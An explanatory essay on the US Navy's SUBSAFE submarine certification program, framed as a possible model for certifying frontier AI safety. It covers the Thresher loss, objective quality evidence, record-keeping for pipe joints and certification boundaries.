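# Certifying safety on objective evidence rather than engineering judgment: submarine practice and frontier AI

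## What does it mean to certify a safety claim on evidence?

The United States Navy began SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, in June 1963, two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank with all 129 people aboard. The program covers keeping seawater out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface if it floods. Fire, weapons and the nuclear reactor fall under other programs. SUBSAFE is run by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. A new submarine cannot start its sea trials until an officer of admiral's rank has certified it. The Navy accepts only what it calls objective quality evidence, which roughly means recorded facts that somebody else can check, so the officer may not certify a submarine on the word of experts, however senior.

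Developers of frontier AI models, general-purpose models that are among the most capable available, now make safety claims when they release a model, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence for those claims. Some people who work on AI safety therefore ask whether a developer could certify a model roughly as the Navy certifies a submarine, based on records that outsiders can verify.

### Claims, certificates, audits and safety cases

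A safety claim asserts that a particular thing is safe under stated conditions, for example "This elevator can safely carry eight people." A certificate is a formal statement, from someone with the authority to make it, that a particular thing met particular requirements on a particular date. An example is the inspector's signed card on the elevator wall. The card covers only the elevator's compliance with the building code in March, which is less than passengers suppose. They infer for themselves that it will hold them in October.

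An audit is a check of work and records against requirements, ideally by someone who did not do the work. For example, an examiner might pick twenty entries from the elevator company's maintenance log, then go to the motor room to see whether the brake in the log is the brake on the machine. Auditors rarely look at everything. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), testimony to a congressional committee by NAVSEA's deputy commander for ship design, described the SUBSAFE audit of a finished boat as a planned sample of the work and an inspection of some of the installed equipment.

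A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The elevator's owner could write one by starting from the claim about eight people, listing the ways the car could fall or trap someone, and giving, for each, the reason it should not happen and the test results that support that reason. The case would cover carrying office workers but not a grand piano. Many British safety standards call for a safety case.

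Under SUBSAFE, the Navy wrote its requirements into a manual, and a shipyard has to show that it met them. The shipyard doesn't have to argue that a boat built to the manual would survive a flood, because whoever set the requirements had to make that argument then. A certificate is therefore good evidence of safety only if the requirements are sound.

### Why a small defect is fatal at test depth

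Test depth is the greatest depth at which the Navy lets a submarine operate in normal peacetime service, and the crew takes the boat down to it during sea trials. It is well short of the depth the hull is designed for. *Run Silent, Run Deep*, a technical page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the American safety margin as 1.5, so a hull designed for 1,500 feet, for example, would have a test depth of 1,000 feet.

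According to the same page's figures, seawater pressure rises by 44.45 pounds per square inch for every 100 feet. At 1,000 feet, the sea pushes on each square inch of the hull with about 445 pounds, roughly thirty times normal air pressure. Engineers design the thick steel hull for this load. The pipes are a less obvious worry. A submarine takes in seawater to cool its machinery, which exposes the pipes and their joints to the full pressure of the sea. One way to make a joint is silver brazing, in which a worker melts a silver alloy to fill and seal the gap between two pipe ends. If the alloy fills only part of the gap, the joint can still look good from the outside.

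Suppose such a joint fails and leaves a hole two inches across. Torricelli's law gives the speed of the incoming jet as *v* = √(2*p*/*ρ*), where *p* is the difference in pressure and *ρ* is the density of seawater. At 1,000 feet, the speed is about 77 meters per second, or 170 miles an hour. The jet narrows as it leaves a rough hole, which reduces the flow to perhaps 60 percent of the ideal rate. Even so, the boat takes on between five and six tonnes of water a minute. At 100 feet, the same hole would let in about a third as much.

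Depth also weakens the crew's means of recovery. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account, the Thresher's pumps moved so little water at test depth that they were useless against flooding. Blowing the ballast tanks (forcing the water out with compressed air to make the boat lighter) could offset only fairly minor flooding. A boat that takes on water also tends to sink. As it does, according to a second U.S. Naval Institute article, the rising pressure speeds up the leak and squeezes the hull into a smaller volume, which reduces its buoyancy. Time magazine, reporting on the Thresher, judged that a crew in those conditions would have to shut off a broken pipe within seconds.

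So someone has to find the bad joint among a great many good ones in the yard, before the boat dives. The people who take the boat down and the officer who lets them did not inspect the joints themselves, so they depend on what someone else tells them.

### Two grounds for the same claim

A shipyard could support the claim that a particular brazed joint will hold at test depth by reporting that its best engineer has looked at the joint and is satisfied. Another could provide the record of a pressure test, the gauge's calibration record, and the signature of the inspector who read the gauge.

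The satisfied engineer is offering engineering judgment. This is a qualified person's conclusion that something is safe, based on experience rather than on a record that others can check. The conclusion may well be right, because someone who has spent thirty years around pipework notices things that no test form covers. But an admiral who has to decide whether a crew may dive cannot inspect that experience, and can only ask whether the engineer is good and whether the engineer is sure. If a second engineer disagrees, the admiral has to weigh two reputations. Ten years later, when the first engineer has retired and another yard opens up the same pipe, that yard has no record of why it was judged safe.

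Someone who doubts the safety claim can check it against the test papers. Suppose the inspector recorded that the pipe held 700 pounds per square inch for ten minutes (again an invented figure). If the gauge read 10 percent high, the actual pressure was only about 636. The calibration record shows the gauge's error, which a technician measured on a known date by comparing the gauge with a more accurate instrument. If the doubter questions whether anyone tested this joint at all, the signature shows whom to ask. Linked records like these form an evidence chain, which lets an outsider trace a safety claim back to the measurements and the people behind it.

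In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on system safety with a chapter on SUBSAFE, Leveson (2011) found a habit of checking throughout the program. The people who do the work often say, "Trust everybody, but check up." Shipyards keep their pressure gauges, torque wrenches and micrometers under a calibration program, and welders have to qualify in the specific procedure each job requires.

The evidence still depends on people's word, and Leveson names their personal integrity as the foundation of the whole program. An inspector can sign for a test that never took place. But a false record is easier to catch than a false opinion, because its date or gauge number may contradict other documents and a second inspector can retest the joint, while there is no way to check later whether an engineer was truly satisfied.

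### What counts as objective quality evidence

The Navy defines objective quality evidence (OQE) roughly as a statement of fact, in numbers or in words, about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. Leveson gives the definition in nearly the same terms as NASA (2002). NASA staff began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 for lessons they could apply to human space flight.

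A statement of fact reports what somebody did or saw, such as "The joint held 700 pounds per square inch for ten minutes and the pressure did not drop." But "The joint is sound" is a conclusion, and two honest inspectors could disagree about it after seeing the same test. The definition covers statements of fact but not the conclusions people draw from them.

The fact need not be a number. *Objective Quality Evidence Definitions* (2025), a list that the Australian submarine builder ASC uses for its own boats, has an entry for a heat treatment record. This is a statement that a supplier heat-treated a batch of nickel aluminium bronze to a named defense standard, and that the delivered part came from that batch. The record doesn't have to include a measurement, but it ties the part to one batch, one process and one standard, so a buyer with doubts knows which furnace log to ask for. Heat treatment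 also shows why the definition mentions services as well as products, since it is something a supplier does to metal and the finished part may look the same with or without it.

The most important requirement is that someone can verify the statement, and Leveson prints those words in italics. This excludes probabilistic risk assessment as well as opinion. Many industries use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident, usually by combining estimates of how often each part fails. SUBSAFE certification does not use it because, Leveson says, such assessments usually cannot be verified. If an analyst puts the chance of a flood at one in a million dives, an inspector cannot confirm that figure by examining the submarine.

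The Navy gives up a numerical estimate of risk when it certifies on objective evidence. An admiral who signs a SUBSAFE certificate cannot say how likely the submarine is to flood, or how much safer it is than another. Officially, the certificate provides "maximum reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty.

Sullivan's testimony lists what counts as evidence in practice. Most of the list is weld forms, mechanical assembly records, pressure test results, and forms from nondestructive testing, which is inspection that leaves the part intact, such as an X-ray. Drawings and system diagrams belong to a separate class of document, since they show how the boat should be rather than what workers did to it. The list also includes waivers and deviations, which are approved exceptions to a requirement. Someone who opens the file in twenty years will need these more than another clean form, because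 they record where a part fell short.

### No evidence, no certificate

Sullivan told the committee that the Navy will not certify work that lacks objective quality evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

Under the rule, the Navy cannot certify a perfect joint made by the best welder in the yard if the form recording it goes missing. The yard has to test the joint again, cut it out and make a new one, or apply for a formal exception. It may lose days even though nothing is wrong with the joint.

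The Navy accepts that waste because a reader of the file cannot tell whether a joint without a record is perfect or bad. It rejects all such joints, losing some good work to avoid passing bad work on trust. This is easy to defend for flooding, which could kill the whole crew. It would be much harder to defend for every lamp and bunk on the boat. SUBSAFE rules apply only inside the certification boundary, the defined set of structures, systems and components on which watertight integrity and recovery depend. Leveson thinks this narrowness makes the program more practical and easier for people to accept.

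Inside the boundary, the requirements bind whoever does the work. NAVSEA writes them into contracts for new submarines and work packages for boats under overhaul. It applies them to boats in service through its *Joint Fleet Maintenance Manual* (2025). The Navy still revises the manual and released a new edition in June 2025.

Requiring objective evidence also makes certification less vulnerable to pressure from managers. A manager who is behind schedule can push an engineer to be satisfied sooner, and the engineer may not notice giving way. That pressure can't produce a missing test record unless someone forges it. NASA's team judged the program "relatively immune to budget pressures" and gave as its reason "no certification, no submarine".

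Sullivan claimed only that the evidence proves people took deliberate steps to comply with the requirements. The records for a joint don't show whether compliance makes the boat safe. If the manual set the test pressure too low, a boat could flood on its first deep dive even though the yard had flawless records for every joint. Someone with experience still has to decide what pressure is enough. SUBSAFE puts that decision in a written requirement, where other engineers can dispute it before a particular boat is waiting to sail.

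## What did the loss of the Thresher show about expert assurance?

The Thresher was the first of a new class of nuclear-powered attack submarines and could dive far deeper than earlier boats. The Navy still withholds the submarine's test depth, but the U.S. Naval Institute cites naval historians who put it at 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for its predecessors. On 9 April 1963 it left Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, in New England, after nine months of repairs and alterations. The yard had reported that all its work was complete and satisfactory, and the captain had agreed. Sixteen of the 129 people aboard worked for the yard, so its assurances were probably sincere.

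### The Navy's reconstruction

The next morning, about 220 miles east of Cape Cod, the crew began a deep dive. A rescue ship, the Skylark, kept in touch from the surface by underwater telephone. At about 09:13 the crew reported minor difficulties and said they were trying to blow the ballast tanks. Two garbled messages followed. At 09:18 Navy listening equipment picked up a noise that a collapsing hull could have made.

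The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) contains the official reconstruction. The court had no wreck to examine and worked largely from sounds. The reactor's coolant pumps stopped or slowed at 09:11, and two other disturbances might have been air rushing into the ballast tanks. The court compared these times with computer simulations of floods of various sizes.

In the version it thought most probable, a pipe in the engine room gave way at about 09:09 and left a hole a little over four inches across. The crew ordered full speed, pointed the bow upward and blew the tanks. The simulated boat had climbed to about 750 feet just before the 09:13 message, which may be why the captain called the difficulties minor. But the crew could not stop the leak. Sullivan told Congress that they could not reach the equipment they needed, and that salt spray short-circuited electrical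 components and shut down the reactor. The boat then had only a battery-powered motor, which could drive it at about five knots.

The crew's last resort was to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. By the court's figures, a four-inch hole at 700 feet could admit up to 31.7 tons of water a minute, while the drain pump and a working ballast blow could together offset only 13.5. The blow also did not work properly, because the air cooled as it expanded and moisture in it froze on the small mesh strainers that kept dirt out of the valves. In a trial the court ordered on a sister boat, the Tinosa, ice blocked and burst the strainers in about thirty seconds. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy had previously tested such systems for only a few seconds at shallow depth.

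### Did the reactor shut down first?

James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, led a volunteer team that sued the Navy for the court of inquiry's papers in 2019. Until then, the public had seen 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2020). A judge ordered the Navy to release the rest, and the papers began to appear in September 2020.

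Bryant's team thinks a major flood was unlikely, relying partly on Bruce Rule, a naval intelligence analyst who briefed the court on the underwater recordings. Rule argues that an electrical failure stopped the coolant pumps, which shut down the reactor, and that the boat sank with its hull intact until the pressure crushed it. The team estimates in a U.S. Naval Institute article that the boat was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet, from some mixture of small leaks and not pumping out enough water. That excess weight would have been enough to sink it without propulsion or a working ballast blow.

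The best evidence for this view is that the Skylark's crew heard no flooding. They heard air blowing and then the hull collapsing, but when the court had a jet of water released at test-depth pressure in a dry dock, the noise was tremendous. Rule says the recording he analyzed had no sound of major flooding either. The Navy has not released that recording. It released a different one, made with the same set of underwater microphones but aimed in the wrong direction, so other analysts can't check Rule's account.

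A Navy spokesperson told The Independent in 2021 that the Navy stood by the court's conclusions, and NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) still attributes the loss to uncontrolled flooding. The court was less certain. It listed a bad brazed joint as only one of several possible sources of a flood, along with a failed hose and undiscovered damage from earlier explosive tests, and warned that conjecture might come to be accepted as fact. Nobody has established whether a pipe burst, or what stopped the pumps.

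The dispute matters less for judging the decision to sail, which people made knowing a good deal about the joints but not how the dive would end.

### What the yard knew about the joints

Brazed joints had already failed seriously on six submarines, including the Thresher itself. The most serious failure was on the Barbel in November 1960, when a five-inch joint failed at about 650 feet. Investigators traced it to poor quality control at Portsmouth, which was building the Thresher at the time. After a one-inch pipe failed on the Thresher in May 1961, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, required welded joints in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, the rest of the boat stayed under the older standards.

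In early 1962 the Navy gained a better way to inspect joints, using ultrasound to measure how much of the gap between two pipes the silver alloy had filled. The standard was lenient, requiring 40 percent overall and at least 25 percent on each of the two bonding surfaces. In August the Bureau of Ships, NAVSEA's forerunner, told Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasound team at work throughout the Thresher's stay and to examine as many joints as possible.

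Portsmouth assigned one team to the inspection, which was not to delay the boat. The team was to start with uninsulated joints and strip insulation from others only if time allowed. By 29 November it had tested 145 of the old joints and rejected 20, or 13.8 percent. The yard's quality staff asked whether to strip the insulation and continue, and on 4 December was told no.

The yard's commander knew the results, and the Thresher's captain received a copy of the decision. According to the U.S. Navy court, neither the results nor the decision reached the Bureau of Ships or any operational commander above the captain. The boat stayed in the yard for four more months as its completion date slipped repeatedly, but the team tested no more old joints under the program.

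### What 20 bad joints in 145 implied

The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Other counts differ, partly because they cover different systems, but 3,000 is good enough for a rough calculation. If 13.8 percent were substandard, that makes 414 joints.

A sample of 145 leaves a margin of error. Suppose that the team had picked its joints at random. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, gives

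(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of bad joints in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p* = 20/145, the interval runs from about 9 to 20 percent, or roughly 270 to 610 bad joints in 3,000.

But the team picked the joints it could reach. Joints in cramped corners are harder to braze as well as to inspect, so the hidden ones may have been worse, though they may also have been better. The formula can't correct for this, so the true number could lie outside the interval. The yard had also remade some joints during the overhaul, and these all passed ultrasound tests, which would lower the total somewhat. Even so, hundreds of substandard joints probably remained on the boat.

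The team tested enough joints to show that something had gone wrong with the brazing. If only 2 percent of the joints had been bad, a random sample of 145 would have included at least one bad joint about 95 percent of the time. The team found 20. But the sample could not show which of the untested joints were bad, and replacing the 20 would not have fixed them.

Finding a particular bad joint takes far more inspection. If exactly one joint in 3,000 is bad, a random inspection of 145 has a 4.8 percent chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, inspectors must examine 95 percent of the joints, or 2,850. A small sample is therefore not enough when a single defect anywhere can sink the boat. Substandard joints were not necessarily about to fail, and most of these might have held for years, but the yard had no way to tell which ones would.

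### The reasoning behind the decision to sail

The yard's confidence had some basis. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, many senior officers accepted the argument that an original joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to test depth, a series of explosive shock tests and a pressure test in the yard. Some evidence supported this. Before the shock tests, inspectors at another shipyard had found eight substandard joints among 115 in the Thresher's hydraulic systems. The Bureau of Ships let six of them stay, and all six survived the explosions.

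Still, forty successful dives are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each dive carried a 2 percent chance of a serious flood, a risk no navy would knowingly accept, a boat would get through forty dives without one about 45 percent of the time. Nearly all the dives also came before the shock tests. After those tests, the Navy kept the boat above 200 feet until it reached the yard, where workers were still finding shock damage in March 1963. The pressure test came after the shock tests, but joints on other submarines had passed pressure tests and then failed at sea.

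Tests on another submarine, the Skipjack, gave Portsmouth a further reason for doubt. Captain John Guerry, the yard's production officer, told a closed session of the U.S. Navy court that ultrasound tests had rejected about one in four of the Skipjack's joints. Excluding joints that had already failed another inspection, the figure was nearly one in five. When the court's president asked whether this had worried the yard's managers about the Thresher, Guerry said he did not believe it had.

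Not every expert shared the yard's confidence. In November 1962, the Thresher's first captain wrote that the boat's greatest danger was "salt water flooding while at or near test depth". Lieutenant Robert Biederman, who supervised the overhaul, thought the crew needed more training, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unraveling the Thresher's Story* (2017). In a drill at the pier shortly before sailing, the crew took twenty minutes to isolate a simulated leak. Biederman sailed anyway and died with the others. No Navy rule made such doubts a reason to keep a boat in port, or required the confident officers to produce more evidence than the worried ones.

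### The missing records

When the U.S. Navy court tried to find out what the yard had done, it often had only people's word. It asked Captain Edward Hamby, the materiel officer on the staff that oversaw the Atlantic Fleet's submarines, how he had made sure that the Thresher's pipes did not share the Barbel's defects. Hamby said that the yard and the crew had reported a thorough visual inspection under pressure, as had one of his own officers, Lieutenant Commander Robert Krag, who died on the Thresher. "I have no documented evidence to indicate that this inspection was done," Hamby told the court.

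The pressure-test records were so poor that the court struggled to work out which joints the yard had tested. Portsmouth also had no standard, central way to track which parts workers had removed from a submarine and which systems were out of use. The crew never received the finished handbook to the boat's systems. An outside firm had copied much of the draft from the handbook for an earlier class, although many of the systems were quite different.

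In 1961 the yard's commander certified the Thresher's machinery as "strong, well constructed and in strict accordance with the contract plans". But during construction, mechanics and their supervisors had done most of the quality checks on their own work, though inspectors tested some systems.

In one case the experts were probably right, but nobody checked their judgment before the crew dived. On 8 March 1963 the yard overpressurized a water tank, which pushed up its top, and the pipes mounted on it, by an inch or two. The yard decided that this had not overstressed the pipes, and neither tested them nor calculated the stress. After the loss, two separate groups calculated the stress and found that it had not been excessive.

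Keeping good records slowed the yard's testing. On the Skipjack, workers tested 284 joints without recording which was which, so nobody could later say which had passed. The Thresher's inspectors had to identify each joint, and they did less testing. Guerry admitted that his staff had "let paperwork bog them down". A yard that wants to test as much and still keep good records needs more inspectors or more time.

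### From the inquiry to SUBSAFE

Sullivan sorted the failings into specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006), a set of NASA training slides, gives a similar list. The specification for the ballast system was itself unsound, and a yard could not have fixed that by documenting its work well. It required enough air to blow all the tanks twice at periscope depth, just below the surface, and made no allowance for greater depth.

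The U.S. Navy court found that the Portsmouth shipyard sometimes treated specifications as goals rather than requirements, and that its workers and managers did not always follow written procedures. It concluded that the managers had not used good judgment when they stopped testing the old joints, and it criticized the Bureau of Ships for auditing the yards too little. It also objected to the normal practice of linking the seawater pipes in two compartments, because the crew might then have to close valves in both to stop one leak. The court blamed no individual for the loss.

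The court wanted yards to use ultrasound to test every brazed joint more than an inch across in the hazardous systems of new submarines, and to certify and document each one. It recommended that they follow specifications and get the Bureau's approval for any exception. It also asked for more audits. The court found that nobody in the Navy had submarine safety as their only responsibility, so it proposed an organization to analyze accidents and share the lessons.

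The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, the same month the court's report went to Congress. On 20 December the Bureau of Ships issued the Submarine Safety Certification Criterion, which set requirements for designing a submarine, first certifying it and keeping it certified.

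## What evidence must exist before a submarine may dive?

According to Sullivan, the Navy changed the December 1963 criterion thirty-seven times over the next eleven years. In 1974 it gathered the rules into the Submarine Safety Requirements Manual, which was still the program's formal basis when Sullivan testified in 2003. A yard has to know which parts of a boat the manual covers before it can produce evidence for that boat.

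### Drawing the certification boundary

The certification boundary covers everything critical to keeping water out or getting back to the surface, including the pressure hull, the pipes that carry seawater, and the system that blows water out of the ballast tanks. The program also covers recovery from a jammed control surface (one of the fins that steer the boat), because a stuck fin can drive a submarine too deep even without a leak.

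The SUBSAFE boundary can run through the middle of a system. Suppose a pump pushes seawater through a cooler to take heat from a loop of fresh water that cools the machinery. A break on the seawater side could sink the boat, so SUBSAFE rules would apply there. A break in the freshwater loop would only spill water already aboard, so the yard could build that side to ordinary standards.

The Navy marks the SUBSAFE certification boundary on system diagrams because a pipefitter can't work out afresh whether each valve falls inside it. It collects the diagrams in SUBSAFE Certification Boundary Books, which it has to keep current for as long as the boat is in service. Everyone who works on a submarine is responsible for knowing whether a job falls inside the boundary. An error in the books would be hard to notice. If a diagram wrongly showed a seawater valve outside the boundary, a worker could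 replace the valve under ordinary rules and leave no SUBSAFE record, and nobody would expect to find one.

The Navy has redrawn the boundary over the years because, according to Sullivan, submarines became better at recovering from a flood and yards became more disciplined about identifying their materials. The program has also had to adapt to fly-by-wire controls on the Seawolf and Virginia classes, in which electronic signals carry the helmsman's commands to the fins.

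SUBSAFE does not cover fire, weapons or reactor accidents, although all three can kill a crew. Other Navy organizations regulate them, and Sullivan told Congress that the program must not "spread or dilute its focus". SUBSAFE also does not try to ensure that a submarine can carry out its mission, so a boat with a broken sonar could in principle still get its certificate.

The drawback of limiting SUBSAFE's scope is that an accident can start with a fault outside it and end with one inside it. James Bryant's team believes that an electrical failure stopped the Thresher's reactor and that the ballast blow then failed. If that is right, the first fault was one that SUBSAFE leaves to other programs. SUBSAFE would have covered the blow system, and a working blow might have saved the boat despite the electrical failure.

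### Four kinds of record

Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies the design, the material, the fabrication and the testing. Each produces its own paperwork.

The design records are mostly drawings, diagrams and systems manuals, along with the boundary books. Somebody also has to show that the design is strong enough, and the Navy's rules for small manned submersibles give a good idea of what this involves. Under the Naval Material Command's *System Certification Procedures and Criteria Manual for Deep Submergence Systems* (1973), a designer's calculations should state every assumption, use the worst dimensions that the drawings allow, consider corrosion, and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the analysis.

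Worst-case dimensions can make a large difference. The stress that internal pressure puts on the wall of a thin pipe is roughly

*σ* = *pr*/*t*,

where *p* is the pressure, *r* is the pipe's radius and *t* is the thickness of its wall. Take a pipe with a radius of one inch and a wall 0.2 inches thick, carrying seawater at 445 pounds per square inch, the pressure at 1,000 feet. The stress is 2,225 pounds per square inch. But suppose the drawing allows the wall to be 0.025 inches thinner than that, and corrosion may remove another 0.05 over the pipe's life. The remaining 0.125 inches of metal would carry 3,560 pounds per square inch, which is 60 percent more.

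Material records show what a part is made of and where it came from. The Navy has two standards for material that are easy to confuse. Material in its Level I program needs a verified composition, so the metal must be tested and the part must be traceable to a particular batch. Material certified for SUBSAFE must meet a testing or fabrication requirement that makes it fit to hold back pressure. Verifying the composition doesn't establish that fitness, because a pipe made of the right alloy can still have a crack in it.

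Fabrication records, such as weld and nondestructive-test forms, document what workers did to the material. Test records show how the finished part or system performed under pressure or in operation.

The Navy learned from its submersibles that people can focus too much on one kind of evidence. It originally called the process for these craft "material certification". By 1973, the Naval Material Command had found that this name led people to concentrate on tracing components and analyzing their chemistry, and to give less attention to how the components worked together, how workers had made them, and whether they passed their tests. For example, a valve can be made of the right bronze, with records tracing it to the furnace, and still be installed backward. The command therefore renamed the process "system certification".

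### One pipe joint, from the mill to the pressure test

An invented example is a brazed joint between a copper-nickel pipe and a valve, on the seawater side of the cooler. Its numbers are also invented, and a real file would vary with the system and the yard. The order of events follows Sullivan's account, in which control of the material begins with the purchase contract and continues through inspection on arrival, storage, handling and installation.

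The pipe mill melts its metal in batches. It analyzes a sample from each batch, records the proportions of copper, nickel and impurities, and marks the batch number on the pipe. The yard has to ask for this record in the contract, because a mill has no reason to send it to a customer buying pipe for ordinary plumbing, and it may be hard to get later.

When the pipe arrives, an inspector compares the number on the metal with the one on the mill's record, measures the wall and looks for damage. Several alloys look alike but differ in strength and in how fast seawater corrodes them, so the inspector may also test the metal. The accepted pipe gets a special tag and goes into a separate store, where a named person is responsible for it.

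Without the separate store, the mill's record could describe a pipe that is not in the boat. Someone in a hurry might take the certified length from an open rack and leave a similar one in its place. A worker who cuts the pipe in two can cause the same problem if the batch number stays only on the half that goes back to the store, so both pieces need the number. If the mill discovers years after installation that a batch was bad, the Navy can use the number to look up where every piece went.

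Next, a worker brazes the joint by following a written procedure that specifies such things as how to clean the surfaces, which silver alloy to use and how hot to make the metal. The yard must already have shown that the procedure produces good joints and that this worker can follow it. The joint's record identifies the worker, the procedure and its edition. The edition matters because old instructions tend to remain in drawers and on laptops. On its download page for the Joint Fleet Maintenance Manual, which applies SUBSAFE rules to boats in service, NAVSEA tells users to discard all CDs and paper copies of earlier versions. It archives those versions only for contracts that still refer to them.

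The worker then signs the form. Sullivan explained that by signing, workers certify they did the job according to the requirements, which they are in a position to know.

An inspector now uses ultrasound to measure how much of the gap the alloy filled. Suppose the alloy bonded 70 percent of one surface and 20 percent of the other. If the surfaces are equal in area, the average is 45 percent, which meets the Navy's 1962 standard for the joint as a whole. But the second surface falls short of the 25 percent minimum for each surface, so the yard has to remake the joint and measure it again. Say the second attempt reaches 80 and 75 percent.

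To pressure-test a section of pipe, workers close it off, fill it with water and pump up the pressure. They use water because it hardly compresses. If a joint breaks, the pressure drops almost at once, whereas compressed air would expand violently and could throw pieces of metal across the workshop. The form records a pressure of 700 pounds per square inch, held for ten minutes, and lists the joints in the section. The Thresher's records often did not show which joints a test had covered.

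The form also gives the gauge's serial number. Suppose a technician finds the gauge accurate in January but finds in July that it reads 10 percent high. Nobody knows when it went wrong, so every test done with it since January is in doubt. The yard can use the serial number on each form to find those tests and repeat them. Otherwise it would have to repeat every test that might have used the gauge, or accept results that may be wrong.

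A joint that passes the pressure test still needs the other records, because the test shows only that it held for ten minutes on one day. A joint with very little alloy in it might also pass, then fail after years of diving and surfacing, which stretch and relax the metal each time. The ultrasound result gives some idea of how much strength the joint has in reserve. The yard also needs the record from the mill, because neither test would reveal that the pipe was made of an alloy that seawater will corrode through in five years.

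Finally, someone independent of the work reviews the file. Much of the review consists of comparing documents. The reviewer can check that the batch number on the assembly record matches the one on the tag, that the brazer's qualification was valid on the day of the work, and that the gauge was within its calibration period. The reviewer can make all of these checks without seeing the joint. The Navy keeps the approved records for the life of the submarine.

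### When a record is missing

Even a careful yard will lose some paperwork. Suppose a boat has 3,000 joints like this one, each joint needs ten records, and the yard loses one record in a thousand. The yard will be missing about 30 of the 30,000 records, which will probably delay certification of about 30 joints.

The trouble a missing record causes depends on which record it is. If the pressure test form is missing, the yard can repeat the test. That may take an hour while the pipe is still exposed, but far longer once workers have insulated it and installed machinery in front of it. The yard can also repeat the ultrasound inspection if someone can reach the joint.

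A lost material record is harder to replace. A technician can analyze a pipe's metal in place and confirm the alloy, but can't identify the batch this way. To find out how much load the metal can bear before it breaks, the yard may have to cut out a piece and pull it apart. Testing a spare length from the same batch would avoid cutting the pipe, but without the record the yard can't prove which batch the pipe came from.

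No test can show who brazed the joint or which procedure they followed. The Navy defines this evidence as records that people make when they do the work, so a new form that the brazer signs from memory wouldn't qualify. It would be the kind of assurance that the court heard in 1963. If the other records can't fill the gap, the yard may have to cut out the joint and start again.

The Naval Material Command's manual covers submersibles that are already built, and possibly in service, but lack the required evidence. The owner may have to re-create it through inspection, nondestructive or destructive tests, and a fresh analysis of the design. For a new craft, the command thought that assembling the evidence should take little time, because a prudent builder would have produced it anyway. Yards therefore have a good reason to collect records during construction.

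The remaining remedy is an approved exception. The yard explains to NAVSEA's technical authority, the office that sets the requirements, how the joint fails to meet them. An engineer with formal responsibility for that subject then identifies the risk and decides whether to accept it. Sullivan said that NAVSEA does not treat such approvals as the norm. The approval goes in the boat's file with the other records.

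### From the shipyard's statement to unrestricted operation

Before a boat may dive, the Navy needs a complete file for every joint. It also has to establish that the files cover the whole boundary and that somebody takes responsibility for them.

Before construction starts, NAVSEA evaluates and authorizes every organization that will do SUBSAFE work. Each contractor has a Naval Supervising Authority, a government office that monitors its performance. When the work is finished, the contractor formally states that it complied with the requirements, and the supervising authority makes a separate statement.

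Auditors then check a sample of the records against the boat. The yard must address the faults they find, and NAVSEA considers its corrections when deciding whether to approve sea trials.

The program manager, who is responsible for the boat's cost and schedule as well as its compliance, works through a formal checklist of the documents that make up the certification package NAVSEA headquarters needs. A senior officer cannot practically read the records of 3,000 joints and so relies on earlier reviews of them. The technical authority and the SUBSAFE office must both approve the package before the program manager presents it to the certifying official. Any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved.

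If the official approves, the boat may begin sea trials. A yard tests pipes and tanks a section at a time, so the deep dive during the trials is the first time since the work began that sea pressure loads the whole boat at once. The dive is also a test, but unlike a failure in the workshop, a failure at test depth would endanger more than a hundred people, often including some of the submarine's designers and senior managers from NAVSEA and the contractors. The package therefore has to justify the dive without relying on the dive's results.

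Approval for sea trials covers only the trials. After a successful trip, the Navy carries out a second review before authorizing unrestricted operation. Even a successful trip can reveal a problem that was not in the original package, such as a leaking valve. The second review lets officials consider what the trials revealed before the crew routinely takes the boat to test depth.

The same sequence applies after a major overhaul, when the yard may have opened hundreds of previously certified systems. The Thresher sank on a post-overhaul dive. Today a program manager could not take that boat to sea on the yard's report alone that all its work was satisfactory. The package would need proper pressure-test records, and somebody would have to deal with the substandard old joints or formally accept the risk.

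### A separate authority for small submersibles

The Navy uses a related but distinct procedure for noncombat craft that carry people underwater. The 1973 manual covers research submersibles such as the Alvin, rescue vehicles, seabed habitats, diving equipment, and the pressure chambers on land in which divers train or decompress. It applies whether the Navy builds, buys or hires the equipment, as long as naval personnel depend on it for their safety.

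The main participants are a sponsor, usually the organization developing or operating the craft, and a System Certification Authority, which decides whether the craft is safe for people. The sponsor first proposes a certification scope, which serves the same purpose as the SUBSAFE boundary. SUBSAFE's manual can define one boundary for all submarines because they are fairly alike. The Naval Material Command thought no single list could suit a bathyscaphe, a diving helmet and a chamber in Florida, so the sponsor drafts a list for each craft and negotiates it with the authority.

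The scope of certification has to include anything whose failure could prevent the occupants from returning to the surface, and whatever keeps them alive in the meantime. It is therefore broader than SUBSAFE's boundary in some respects, and can include breathing gas, firefighting equipment, communications, and the written procedures for operating and maintaining the craft. The scope also depends on where the craft will go. Propulsion might be left out for a submersible working in open water, since the crew can drop weights and float up. Under a cliff or overhang, floating up could trap the craft, so its propulsion may need certification too.

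The list stays manageable because the manual considers only recovery from a single failure. A craft with 1,000 critical parts has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs, and no sponsor could analyze them all. Ignoring the pairs is reasonable if failures are rare and independent, but one failure can cause another. In the Navy's account of the Thresher, a burst pipe sprayed salt water on electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening. The manual partly allows for this by requiring an analysis of what happens when each subsystem fails.

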